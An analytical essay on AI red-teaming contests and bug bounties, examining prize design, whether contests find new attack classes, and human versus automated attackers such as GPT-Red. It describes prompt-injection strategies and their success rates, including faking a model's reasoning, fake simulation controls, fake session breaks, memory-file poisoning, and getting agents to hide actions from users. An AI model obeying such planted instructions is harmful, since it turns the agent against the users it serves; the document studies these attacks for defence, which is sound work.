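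Testing before release has limits too. A developer may keep training the model during the contest, so some breaks may no longer work on the released version, and that version may have flaws that contestants never had a chance to find. Ozment also doubted that companies rushing to market would keep testing until the reports stopped. A contest with a fixed end date is easier to fit into a release schedule, but it may close while contestants are still finding flaws.

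### Contests that keep coming back

Recurring contests give a developer less need to choose between testing before and after release, because it can enter each new model when the model is ready. Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest was planned as a quarterly event but was running monthly by the summer of 2026.

A series also gives contestants more reason to learn the work. Ozment argues that long sequences of rewards let testers spread the initial effort of learning a product over many searches. Similarly, a red teamer who expects another contest next month can spend this month developing a method that may not win a prize until later. Organisers also gain new material from a series, and the 2025 challenge's researchers plan to update their benchmark with attacks from future competitions.

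But contestants can again have a reason to wait, because sponsors receive the attacks after each contest and can train their next models to resist them. Using an attack now may therefore make it less useful later. Suppose an attack would earn $500 this month, and has a 40 percent chance of still working next month if the contestant uses it now or an 80 percent chance if she saves it. If next month's prize is also $500, using the attack now earns $700 on average over the two months, and saving it earns $400. If next month's prize is $3,000, using it now earns $1,700 on average, and saving it earns $2,400.

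These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any series in which one contest has a much larger prize pool than the rest. If the organiser announces the large pool well in advance, the smaller contests before it may get fewer good attacks. Keeping the pools similar, or announcing the large one only shortly before it opens, would reduce the temptation to hold attacks back. Contestants who compete every month might still guess that a bigger prize is coming.

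Frequent contests also make results harder to compare over time. If regular contestants improve between June and October, a more robust model could have the same attack success rate in October as its predecessor had in June. Organisers could check for this by including one unchanged model in every contest. If the rules stayed the same and the scenarios were similar, a rise in that model's attack success rate would give them some idea of how much the contestants had improved.

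## Do contests find only attack classes that are already known?

A contest can produce thousands of breaks and still teach developers little. Most contestants arrive with methods that have worked for them before, and prizes usually depend on the number of breaks, so reusing a method earns more than looking for another. Organisers also list the forbidden actions in advance, so judges cannot credit an attack that causes a different kind of harm. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, the rules page of the 2025 agent challenge, named five categories of misbehaviour before any attacks began.

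A contest that finds only known attack classes can still produce new templates, which are attack texts that can be reused in many scenarios by changing a few words. For example, telling an AI model that it is inside a game is an old attack class, but a contestant might write a new and particularly convincing version with a fake control panel. A developer can use examples of a template to train a model to resist it. A new class is probably more useful to the developer, because defences built against older classes may not stop it.

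### The late-2025 injection contest

The best data come from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a $40,000 contest held in late 2025. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues built 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping, healthcare or home automation. In 15, it worked on a software project's code, and in the other eight it operated a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

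Each scenario began partway through a conversation and left one gap, such as the body of a marketing email, for the contestant's hidden instructions. The agent then took a single turn. In one scenario, a user asked for any urgent emails, and the contestant had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The forbidden action was always close to what the agent was doing, so it would not look out of place.

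A trial wave contained four scenarios, and two main waves contained the other 37. Gray Swan gave each contestant different random code names for the models, which made it harder for people to concentrate on the weakest model. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

Contestants broke every model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5 percent (roughly 60 of about 12,000 attempts), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5 percent (roughly 1,700 of about 19,600). In the main waves, contestants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios and Opus in 13.

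The attack success rate also varied by type of agent, from 4.8 percent for agents using tools to 3.1 percent for those operating a screen and 2.5 percent for those writing code. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, and they suspect this made attacks harder because the transcripts may resemble what the models saw in safety training.

### From 272,000 attempts to 27 strategies

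The researchers then used AI models to work out what the contestants had done. Gemini 3 Flash identified up to eight strategies in each attack and wrote more than 150,000 descriptions of them. Software turned each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped similar ones into nearly 1,000 clusters. Gemini 3 Flash named each cluster after reading ten random examples. Gemini 3 Pro then cut the names down to a short list, which the researchers checked by hand. They relabelled every attempt using the final list of 27 strategies. The average attempt combined four of them.

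These are the three strategies with the highest success rates, the two most common and the two least successful:

| Strategy | Attempts | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faking the model's own reasoning | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Telling the model not to think about safety | 13,494 | 4.1% |
| Promising rewards or threatening punishment | 6,575 | 4.0% |
| Offering a plausible justification | 138,511 | 3.5% |
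| Ordering the model to act silently | 119,485 | 3.0% |
| Switching languages | 1,550 | 1.9% |
| Appealing to emotions | 1,152 | 1.6% |

The three most successful strategies in the late 2025 contest were all known before it opened. Dziemian and colleagues call two of them, telling the model not to think and offering rewards or threats, "classic 'social engineering' style" strategies, and note that earlier research had discussed them at length. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had already listed the third, faking the model's reasoning, among the common strategies in the spring 2025 challenge. The others on that list were replacing the agent's instructions with fake ones, which in one variant or another broke every model in every scenario, and pretending that a new session had begun.

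I wouldn't put much weight on the ranking itself.

Of the 27 success rates, 24 lie between 3.0 and 4.3 percent, close to the overall rate of 3.2 percent. Most attempts combine several strategies, so one strategy's rate may reflect the effect of another. A prolific contestant who always attacks in the same way can also shift a rate. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, so fake reasoning may work differently on models that do reason.

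This way of sorting would probably hide a new class, which is a bigger problem for the novelty question. If three contestants found a new method, Gemini 3 Flash might describe it in familiar terms, the software would group it with its nearest neighbours, and the cut from 1,000 clusters to 27 strategies would fold it into a broader heading. The rarest strategy on the final list still appeared in 1,152 attempts. The sorting suits the researchers' aim, which was to find common patterns. A test for novelty would compare each break with a catalogue of methods published before the contest, and neither of Gray Swan's two papers reports such a comparison. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's paper on its automated attacker, describes that system's attacks as novel, but this is the developer's own judgement.

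### One template, 21 scenarios

Contests seem better at finding templates. Dziemian and colleagues searched for breaks with nearly the same text in different scenarios. They linked any two breaks whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the embeddings point in the same direction). They then kept the groups that covered at least three scenarios.

| Template | Scenarios | Models | Breaks | Contestants |
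| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake controls for a simulated world | 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| Official-looking document that cancels the usual rules | 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| "High-priority" rules set off by lines and emojis | 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Invented ethical modes that govern how to read the rules | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Harmless text that leads into the instructions | 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

A different person wrote each of the four templates that reached the most scenarios. The contest might have missed these templates if those four people had not taken part, which is reasonable evidence for inviting many participants. The nine people who wrote the last template may have arrived at it independently because they all knew the same techniques.

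The broadest template used a known idea. Presenting a task as a game or simulation is one of the 27 strategies, and 9,263 attempts used it. The contestant contributed a version that worked in half the scenarios with minimal changes. A developer would want to know about that version, even if it already knew that fictional framing works on models.

The timing of the breaks also suggests that contestants learned something during the contest. For each model, the researchers plotted total breaks against total attempts. The lines are mostly straight, but those for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, two Chinese open-weight models, bend sharply upward around the time contestants found widely effective templates. Three other models' lines steepen between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps for the same reason. Someone may instead have arrived with a good template and taken a while to try it on those models.

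The spring 2025 challenge produced similar templates. Its researchers used a stricter similarity threshold of 0.9 and highlighted groups that covered at least five scenarios and two models. One template, which had a slot for almost any harmful request, worked in 58 percent of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33 percent on both Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R. Most attacks, though, were closely tailored to one scenario and one model. The researchers also mapped the successful attacks by similarity and found distinct groups within a single scenario, which roughly matched different strategies. But the map compares the attacks only with each other, so it can't show whether any of them were new.

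In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) come closer to comparing attacks with what was already known. They combined 20 public datasets into 444,498 attack instructions and labelled thousands of them using a language model and human checks. They sorted attacks into six classes by what the attacker manipulates: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily a filter can read it, the reason to comply, the supposed situation, or the form of the reply. Most attacks combined several techniques from only a few of the classes. However, contestants in LLMail-Inject favoured classes that ordinary benchmarks neglect.

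A contest can expose a gap in existing tests without finding anything new to the field. Contestants' preferences are weak evidence of what works, since only about 2 percent of the distinct submissions in the combined data from LLMail-Inject and another contest succeeded. The six classes are also so broad that almost any break will seem to fit one of them, which makes a seventh hard to find. Damianakis and Psounis do set out criteria for adding a class, and they treat the list's coverage as a hypothesis that could be wrong. Comparing exact wording would have the opposite problem, because almost any break would look new.

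### Attacks that beat the strongest model

After the late-2025 contest, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario. They tested them on all 13 models from the contest and on two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked in 44 to 81 percent of tries on each of the other models. The 276 that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B worked in 0 percent of tries on Opus and 1 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in 25 to 64 percent on weaker models.

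CAISI also stresses that attacks transferred mostly from robust models to weaker ones. The same was true in the spring contest, where models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues think that to get past strong safety training, an attack has to exploit something fundamental about how models follow instructions, while simple tricks are enough for a weak model.

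This is plausible, but some of the difference could come from the scenarios. Contestants broke Opus in only about a third of the main scenarios, presumably the easier ones, so an attack from that set had a better chance on any model. Qwen's attacks came from a wider range, including scenarios where nobody broke Opus. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would help separate the two explanations. Contestants could also carry an attack from one model to the next, so they may have developed some of the 44 on weaker models.

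The sample of 44 attacks is also small. Even if the attacks were all independent, the lowest transfer rate, 44 percent, would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. An attack that works once may also fail when repeated on the same model.

Still, at those rates, an attack that beat Opus would break between six and eleven of the other 14 models on average. A sponsor who pays the same for every break pays no more for that attack than for one that works only on Qwen and weaker models. This supports larger prizes for breaking hard targets, particularly when several developers share the cost and the data.

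The premium does not have to be very large, because someone whose attack works on many models can also win prizes for the weaker ones, unless the organiser pays less for repeat uses of the same attack.

Hard targets can also lead people to change their methods. In *Agent Red-Teaming*, Croft interviews Clovis Mint, one of the five contestants who tied for the most breaks in the spring challenge. In one indirect scenario, his usual method worked on every model except the two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He spent several hours rewording it without success, then started over by testing whether the model would obey a harmless request hidden in a product description. It did, and ten minutes later he had a working attack.

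If the prize had covered only breaks on easy models, he would have had no reason to spend those hours. But his second approach, which faked the end of the product data and the start of a new conversation, wasn't new. LLMail-Inject contestants had imitated the start of new messages the previous winter. So an experienced attacker switched methods because the target was hard, but others already knew the method he switched to. Another leading contestant, Wyatt Walls, said the challenge was a race and that his prompts were good enough to work but not best practice.

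### Why more breaks don't mean more classes

In the late-2025 contest, breaks accumulated at a fairly steady rate on every model. Dziemian and colleagues reasonably conclude that even the robust models remain vulnerable to people who keep trying. But contestants could have kept up that rate without finding new methods, because someone with one good template can score steadily by reusing it across scenarios. The researchers removed exact duplicates within each pairing of model and scenario, but an attack with one word changed still counted as another break.

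A more useful figure would be the chance that the next break belongs to a class nobody has found yet. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know whether the next animal they catch will be a new species, and *STADS* (2018) applies their methods to software testing. One of these is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. Applied to a contest, it is

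chance that the next break is a new class ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of classes with exactly one break so far and n is the total number of breaks. If many classes have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all.

Suppose a contest produces 1,000 breaks in 30 classes, and six of those classes have one break each. The estimated chance that the next break belongs to a new class is 6/1,000, or 0.6 percent, so the expected wait for a new class is about 167 more breaks. At $3 a break, the sponsor would pay about $500 in prizes. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats the same estimate as a measure of the risk that remains when testing stops.

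Copying can make this figure badly wrong. If most of the 1,000 breaks come from people reusing their own attacks, counting each class only once per contestant might reduce them to 200 finds. Nine classes that seemed common might each turn out to be the work of one person. With the original six, that makes 15 classes with a single find, so the estimate becomes 15/200, or 7.5 percent, and the next new class should appear after about 13 more finds. Counting every break gave an estimate less than a twelfth as large.

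In the late-2025 contest, for example, the simulation template accounted for 63 breaks, but only one person found it. Counting contestants instead of breaks corrects for this, but not for people who copy each other or learned from the same guide.

The answer also depends on how finely researchers sort the attacks. All 27 strategies on the contest's final list appeared more than 1,000 times, so the estimated chance that the next attempt uses a new strategy is zero. This is because the researchers had merged everything rare. The estimate might have been different with the original 1,000 clusters.

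Fixed scope is harder to correct for. The estimate applies to the next break found with the same kind of scenarios, rules and contestants. If every attack has to work in a single turn, a low estimate is not evidence about attacks that take ten. The method suits software testing, where a program often generates inputs in a consistent way, but contestants learn, follow the prize money and drop methods that stop paying. An organiser could sensibly use the estimate to decide whether to run the same contest for another week, but not to claim that attackers have run out of ideas.

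### Prizes for creativity

The simplest way to reward novelty is to ask judges to pick the attacks that surprise them. Gray Swan tried something close to this in a small contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference. It offered four $250 prizes, for the most elegant attack, the best use of persuasion, the most creative abuse of the model's tools or instructions, and the break that used the least text. The creativity prize was for an attack the judges would never have thought of.

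Only that prize came close to rewarding a new method, since an elegant or very short attack can belong to a known class. Even so, the judges could recognise only what was new to them. They could also change the categories after seeing the entries. That makes sense when nobody knows what will be submitted, but contestants can't judge their chances, so p in the entry condition becomes a guess. An unknown chance of winning $250 might be enough for an afternoon at a conference, but it won't pay for weeks of research.

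A panel could not read all 62,000 breaks from the spring challenge, but it could ask each contestant to nominate one attack and explain what was new about it. Many of the 2,000 entrants would not respond, so the panel might be able to read every nomination.

### Paying for each distinct method

None of the contests described so far has paid by the number of distinct attack methods. The second phase of LLMail-Inject came closest, by using a blocklist of earlier attacks. Researchers who train attack software have faced a similar problem, because a program rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever works.

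*AutoPI* (2026) describes two broad ways of measuring variety, one of which uses the distance between attacks, for instance between their embeddings. According to earlier work that *AutoPI* cites, trained attackers tend to game rewards for diversity. Contestants would probably do the same if money depended on it. Someone could word one method as a legal notice, a recipe and a weather report, and collect three prizes for texts that look very different but exploit the same weakness.

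*AutoPI* instead counts how many techniques from a fixed catalogue the attacker covers. This is harder to game, because rewording an attack doesn't increase the count. But a catalogue contains only methods that the people who wrote it know about. A contest that paid for each catalogue entry covered would get better coverage of known classes, which is useful, though it might have no category for a new one.

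An organiser could combine the catalogue with a large prize for any break that doesn't fit it. For example, the contest might pay $200 to the first person to use each listed technique on a robust model, and $10,000 for an unlisted technique. Many people would then claim that their attack was unlisted. If 500 people made that claim and an expert paid $100 an hour spent half an hour on each, the reviews would cost $25,000. A deposit that contestants lose if their claim is frivolous would reduce the number of claims, but it might also deter newcomers who can't tell whether their method is original.

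### Opening up the scope

If contests paid for any serious harm, listed or not, judges would no longer be limited to recognising what organisers had thought of. Bug bounties already work roughly like this, but they often exclude the attacks that AI contests are about. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's dedicated programme for AI products excludes prompt injections, though perhaps not every type. Researchers had already earned more than $430,000 for flaws in Google's AI products before the programme launched.

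An open scope makes judging slower and less consistent. In most of the late-2025 scenarios, a program could check whether the agent had taken one particular action. If contestants can choose the harm, a person has to decide whether it matters, whether the agent caused it and how much to award for it. Models also become difficult to compare, because contestants will have tried to make each one do different things.

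Organisers can get some of the benefit by adding new tasks themselves. The late-2025 contest, for example, required attackers to hide what they had done from the user, which most earlier benchmarks had ignored. It produced thousands of examples of a problem researchers had barely measured, though the methods were mostly familiar. Indirect Prompt Injection Black widened the range again in 2026 by including the software that runs an agent, but contestants still worked from scenarios Gray Swan wrote.

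### Flaws in products that people use

Some of the most serious recent flaws were outside the scope of the 2025 contests. Damianakis and Psounis list one in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker steal data without the user clicking. Another, in GitHub Copilot, let an attacker run code remotely, and a third led to an account takeover through an AI-powered browser. LLMail-Inject and Gray Swan's two agent contests used simulated environments, so contestants could not have found flaws that depended on how these three products were built.

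The late-2025 contest also left out the filters that companies put around their models. Gray Swan asked some developers to switch them off so that contestants could attack the models directly. Removing the filters makes the models easier to compare, but it means contestants can't test methods for getting past them. LLMail-Inject included such defences.

These products were out of scope, but the attack classes may not have been. LLMail-Inject had already covered data theft through an email assistant, so at least the general idea was known. A developer could learn from a contest that its model is vulnerable to hidden instructions and still miss the fault in its own product that lets an attacker exploit that weakness.

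Attacks on an agent's memory are a clearer gap. The attacker uses an email or web page to plant instructions in a file that the agent will read again in later sessions. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested this on OpenClaw, an AI agent that keeps such files. With the instructions in its memory file, the agent later carried out the attacker's action in 43 percent of 30 cases when it ran on GPT-5.4, and in 93 percent when it ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The late-2025 contest gave agents only one turn, so contestants had no later session to attack.

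Damianakis and Psounis would not count this as a new class, because they see attacks through memory as familiar methods arriving by a new channel. The hidden text works on the model in much the same way. The difference matters more to a developer than this view suggests, because an agent's trust in its own notes is a separate weakness from its trust in a stranger's email. Fixing it means checking what the agent writes down as well as what it reads. An organiser could add a second session to a contest fairly easily, but would have to think of it before the contest opened.

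## Who enters, and what do automated attackers change?

Most people who enter an AI red-teaming contest contribute very little to it. In the late-2025 injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that the 50 most active of the 464 contestants accounted for about 88 percent each of the attempts, submissions and breaks. Those 50 averaged roughly 4,800 attempts and 150 breaks each, while the other 414 averaged about 80 attempts and two or three breaks.

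The matching percentages are a little surprising. If the busiest contestants were also much more skilful, their share of the breaks should be larger than their share of the attempts. They seem to have got more breaks mainly by trying more often. But they may have spent many attempts on hard models after finishing the easy ones, which would lower their success rate and hide their skill. The 50 people with the most attempts may also not be the 50 with the most breaks.

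Either way, the results depend heavily on who enters. If ten of the 50 had not taken part, the contest would have lost about a sixth of its breaks. Organisers can't tell in advance who these people will be, which is another reason for open entry.

### A smaller pool of testers

Some of the most successful early entrants had no background in security. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking models.

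Fredrikson says the work has become harder since then. In 2024, contestants often jailbroke open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually jailbreak them within about a day. To hijack an agent, an attacker may now have to plant hidden text on a website or post images to a forum that the agent will read. Fredrikson believes that fewer people are both able and willing to do this. About 15,000 people belong to the Arena's Discord channel. That number hasn't fallen, but he says it would have if Gray Swan hadn't worked hard to keep members interested.

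Turnout fell sharply between the spring 2025 challenge and the late-2025 contest, but the prize money did too, so the drop only weakly supports his account. Discord membership is a poor measure of how many people can do the work. The late-2025 turnout equaled about 3 percent of that membership.

Fredrikson also has a commercial interest in the subject, since a company with a large community of skilled testers has more to sell if such testers are scarce. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that Gray Swan uses Arena data to train Shade, its automated attacker, and Cygnal, a filter it sells to companies. Investors recently valued the business at $200 million.

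It also needs new recruits, and Fredrikson told Kahn that even an undergraduate in a non-technical subject could "probably get from I've never done this before to pretty competent" without years of experience. This claim and the claim that 50 people do most of the work could both be true, because becoming competent is much easier than becoming one of those 50. Both claims serve Gray Swan's interests, and Fredrikson offered no measurements of skill to support either.

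### What contestants gain besides cash

Forbes BiH profiles Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment, who started jailbreaking models because he found it funny to watch them fail. He earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges over nearly a year, or less than $10 per challenge. Given the entry condition, someone with his salary probably wouldn't do this for the prize money alone.

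Gray Swan has used jobs as a reward from the start. In *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*, Dziemian promised winners priority when they applied for jobs and internships at the company. In its late-2025 network-hacking contest, Gray Swan said it would consider top performers for confidential contracts with AI laboratories and other businesses. According to Kahn, some of this private work involves models without their usual safeguards and is open only to vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements. The redesigned Arena also offers certificates and beginners' challenges that stay open between the big contests.

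Reputation is the main reward in the Proving Ground, a series for which Gray Swan releases four new tasks every Wednesday. Contestants earn ten points for each break, recognition for speed and for taking part week after week, and a public profile that they can show to employers. These rewards cost Gray Swan very little. But a break earns the same points on the weakest model as on the strongest, and contestants receive a skill label for every task they attempt, even if they fail. An employer who relied on these profiles would learn more about people's persistence than about their ability.

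### What keeps people away

Contestants who enter to build a reputation can't publish their best work immediately. The 30-day secrecy rule from the spring 2025 challenge also applies in other Gray Swan contests, and the company's general rules forbid sharing until it has awarded all the prizes. Even within a month, somebody else could publish the same method first. People who do private work under a non-disclosure agreement may never be able to describe it.

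The general rules also exclude anyone under 18 and anyone taking part from Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria or Cuba. Gray Swan doesn't explain the list of countries, but sanctions are the likely reason. The rules don't stop people in those countries from attacking real systems, and a contest that excludes them gives developers no direct evidence of what those attackers can do.

The $100 payout threshold in the spring 2025 challenge will have put off some casual entrants. Better-paid work gives the best contestants a reason to leave. Someone who wins a private contract has less time for breaks that pay a few dollars each. Gray Swan may therefore be shrinking its own pool of contestants by hiring from it, although the prospect of a contract presumably also attracts entrants.

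### People against a search program

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues compared a public contest with automated attacks on the same targets. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

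More than 500 people took part in the contest, which covered five defences against indirect prompt injection:

- Spotlighting was also one of the defences in LLMail-Inject.
- Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.
- PromptGuard and Protect AI's detector scan for injections.
- MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's real request, and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same action.

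The researchers' list of ten models contains six distinct models, some of which were entered at more than one reasoning setting. The six are Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, xAI's Grok 4 and Cohere's Command A. Contestants saw only pseudonyms for the models and didn't know whether a defence was running.

First place paid $8,000, second $3,500 and third $1,500, and the next four places paid between $250 and $600. On each challenge, the organisers also gave $200 to the person with the shortest successful prompt. A rival could take over this prize by finding a shorter prompt.

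A successful attack scored 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, the word fragments that models read. Shortening an attack from 300 tokens to 100 gained 200 points, while breaking another target with a 300-token attack gained 4,700. The ranking mostly rewarded people for breaking many targets, and the $200 prizes gave them a reason to return to a target they had already broken.

Nasr and colleagues offered the $200 prizes to encourage innovation. The design keeps a target worth attacking after the first break, while the organisers still pay only one person. But contestants could also win by trimming words from an old method. Someone with a very short attack might do best to submit it just before the deadline, when rivals have no time to beat it.

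Contestants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON. The researchers could compare people with one of their automated attacks in 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defence. This attack was a search program that used a language model to keep rewriting its most promising attempts.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
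| --- | --- |
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best contestant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program, with up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |

Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The program beat two of those people, and the best person was only about two scenarios ahead of it.

The contestants' perfect score is less impressive given that up to several hundred people attacked each scenario, while the program had a single run. Nasr and colleagues think the program would have done significantly better with several fresh starts. The result is good evidence that a crowd finds attacks that one run of a program misses, but it isn't good evidence that a typical contestant is a better attacker than the program.

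Some of the contest's success rates are also poor measures of the defences. Contestants succeeded in 28.8 percent of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, and in 43.7 percent with Spotlighting. Spotlighting is unlikely to have made the model that much more vulnerable. Different people may have attacked the two versions, or contestants may have practised on one and reused their attacks on the other.

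### GPT-Red against the contestants

Nine months later, OpenAI reported a very different result. *GPT-Red* argued in July 2026 that existing red-teaming methods did not scale and had become a bottleneck. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward whenever it caused a genuine failure. The defenders earned one for resisting while still finishing their tasks, so the attacker had to keep improving.

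OpenAI then ran GPT-Red on a copy of the late-2025 injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red broke 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human red teamers.

OpenAI was testing its own system, and the comparison favoured GPT-Red in some ways. OpenAI gave GPT-Red as much computing power as some of its largest post-training jobs. The contestants divided their time among 13 models, and GPT-5.1 received the fewest attempts because Gray Swan added it only for the last wave. But GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, and the gap is too large for the schedule alone to explain.

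For someone deciding whether to pay contestants, it would be more useful to know how many scenarios people broke that GPT-Red didn't. The two percentages don't show this, because GPT-Red failed on 16 percent of the scenarios, and the 13 percent that people broke could all be among its failures or all among its successes. A contest would add a lot to GPT-Red if they were all failures, but no newly broken scenarios if they were all successes, though people might still have used different methods.

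Help Net Security reports that an early version of GPT-Red produced an attack called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95 percent of the time. Contestants were already faking models' reasoning in the spring of 2025, so GPT-Red may have found a much stronger version of a known attack, but it doesn't seem to have found a new attack class. Nasr and colleagues likewise saw no completely new strategy in their search program's attacks.

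GPT-Red has also worked outside contest scenarios. OpenAI used it to attack an AI-run vending machine, built by Andon Labs, in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the machine to cut one item's price to 50 cents, sell an expensive new item for the same amount and cancel another customer's order.

### Thousands of copies of one trick

Automated attackers can repeat themselves even more than contestants do. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They ran two attack programs against the same small model on 560 tasks, then trained one copy of the model to resist the successful attacks from each program. They tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

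| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst result after training on them | 19 of 40 tasks hijacked | 11 of 40 tasks hijacked |

In three of the four set-ups the researchers tried, the program that found more attacks produced the weaker defence. They think the programs reused a few tricks from task to task. Both programs included checks meant to encourage variety, but the checks measured wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

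The researchers tested only forty tasks and chose ones that simple attacks had already broken. The two programs also differ in more than the variety of their attacks. Still, the experiment illustrates the danger of paying for each successful attack. In a contest with a shared prize pool, someone running PISmith would have earned more than someone running RL-Hammer, though RL-Hammer's attacks were more useful to the developer.

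The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack program an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique it hasn't found before. Standard attacks on agents trained with PIPETTE succeeded less than half a percent of the time on average, but attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 tasks. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, so these results can't be attributed to the reward for new techniques alone.

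### What the contest rules allow

Gray Swan's general rules in 2025 banned automated tools for both writing and submitting attacks, and the spring challenge had a similar rule. In the Proving Ground, contestants could use AI tools to help write their attacks but had to send every message by hand. In the hacking contest that November and December, contestants could deploy AI agents at any point, because Gray Swan wanted to measure how much AI helps an attacker.

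The 2026 rule that a person must operate each agent should stop contestants from leaving one to run unattended. It doesn't settle whether they may ask another AI model to write the attack.

The Proving Ground's rule is the easiest to enforce. A platform can spot messages that arrive faster than anyone could send them, but it can't reliably tell whether a contestant wrote an attack or copied it from a chatbot, so a complete ban will mostly restrain honest people. Gray Swan has a reason to want one, since Forbes BiH describes the company's human attack data as its advantage. If contestants submit machine-written attacks, sponsors may be paying prize money for attacks their own software could produce more cheaply.

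### What happens to the prizes

Automation lowers c, the cost of an attempt, in the entry condition. Suppose an automated attempt costs five cents and 3 percent of attempts succeed. Each break then costs about $1.67, well below the $2.77 per break that the spring 2025 challenge paid. If the rules allowed it, people would run attack programs until the extra breaks diluted the shared pot enough to eliminate the profit. Anyone writing attacks by hand would earn almost nothing, and the sponsor would have paid for thousands of breaks that it could have generated itself.

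These numbers are invented, but automation is already cheap in the related field of penetration testing, which means breaking into computer systems with the owner's permission. Gray Swan says its study with Stanford found that specialised AI agents can outperform most human professionals at this work for a fraction of the cost.

Bug bounties are also more exposed to the cost of reviewing invalid reports, because a person usually has to read each one. Suppose a valid report earns $1,000. If a report takes $150 of someone's time to prepare, it is worth submitting only if it has at least a 15 percent chance of being valid. If an AI model can write one for $1, a 0.1 percent chance is enough. At $50 per review, the programme would spend about $330 on reviews for each valid report at the first threshold and $50,000 at the second. Most reports would have a better chance than the minimum, but the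 sender has no reason to consider the reviewer's time.

A programme can protect itself by requiring each report to include a demonstration that software can check. In this example, a $10 deposit, refunded for valid reports, would make a report worth sending only if it had at least about a 1 percent chance of being valid. OpenAI's 15 percent bonus for high-quality reports encourages care, but it doesn't make worthless reports more expensive to send.

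AI contests can handle a flood of bad submissions better, because automated judges assess most of them. People would still have to review appeals and claims that an attack is new. If a contest paid a large bonus for originality, contestants could use AI to write hundreds of persuasive arguments that an old attack was original.

A sponsor could respond by running its own attack program before the contest opens, then paying people only for the targets that survive. In the comparison by Nasr and colleagues, the program broke 20 of the 29 scenarios. The contest's seven ranking prizes totaled $14,600, or about $500 per scenario. Contestants broke all nine scenarios that the program couldn't, and dividing the same money among those nine would come to about $1,600 each.

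This would also help the organiser set prizes in advance, by giving a rough measure of how hard each target is. A scenario can survive one run of a program by luck, so the organiser should do several runs, preferably with different programs. Paying only for unbroken targets would give contestants no reason to look for a second way to break the others, so the organiser could keep a smaller prize for attacks that still work after the developer has trained the model on everything the program found.

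Newcomers would lose out under this arrangement because the easy targets they learn on would no longer pay. Gray Swan's beginner challenges may partly make up for this if enough people are willing to practise for a certificate.

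## What does an unclaimed prize show?

An unclaimed prize for breaking an AI system does not prove that the system is secure. On February 3, 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that nobody had won such a prize. It opened a revised system to the public the same day, and four entrants beat it within a week.

### The prize nobody won

Both tests targeted Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic puts around a model. One filter checks the user's message, another checks the model's reply as it appears, and either can stop the exchange. Anthropic trains them on examples that an AI model writes from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content.

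*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test, a bug bounty run with HackerOne. Anthropic invited 405 people from about 800 applications, using one of its own models to grade applicants for effort, skill and ethics. The researchers counted 183 people as active because they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times.

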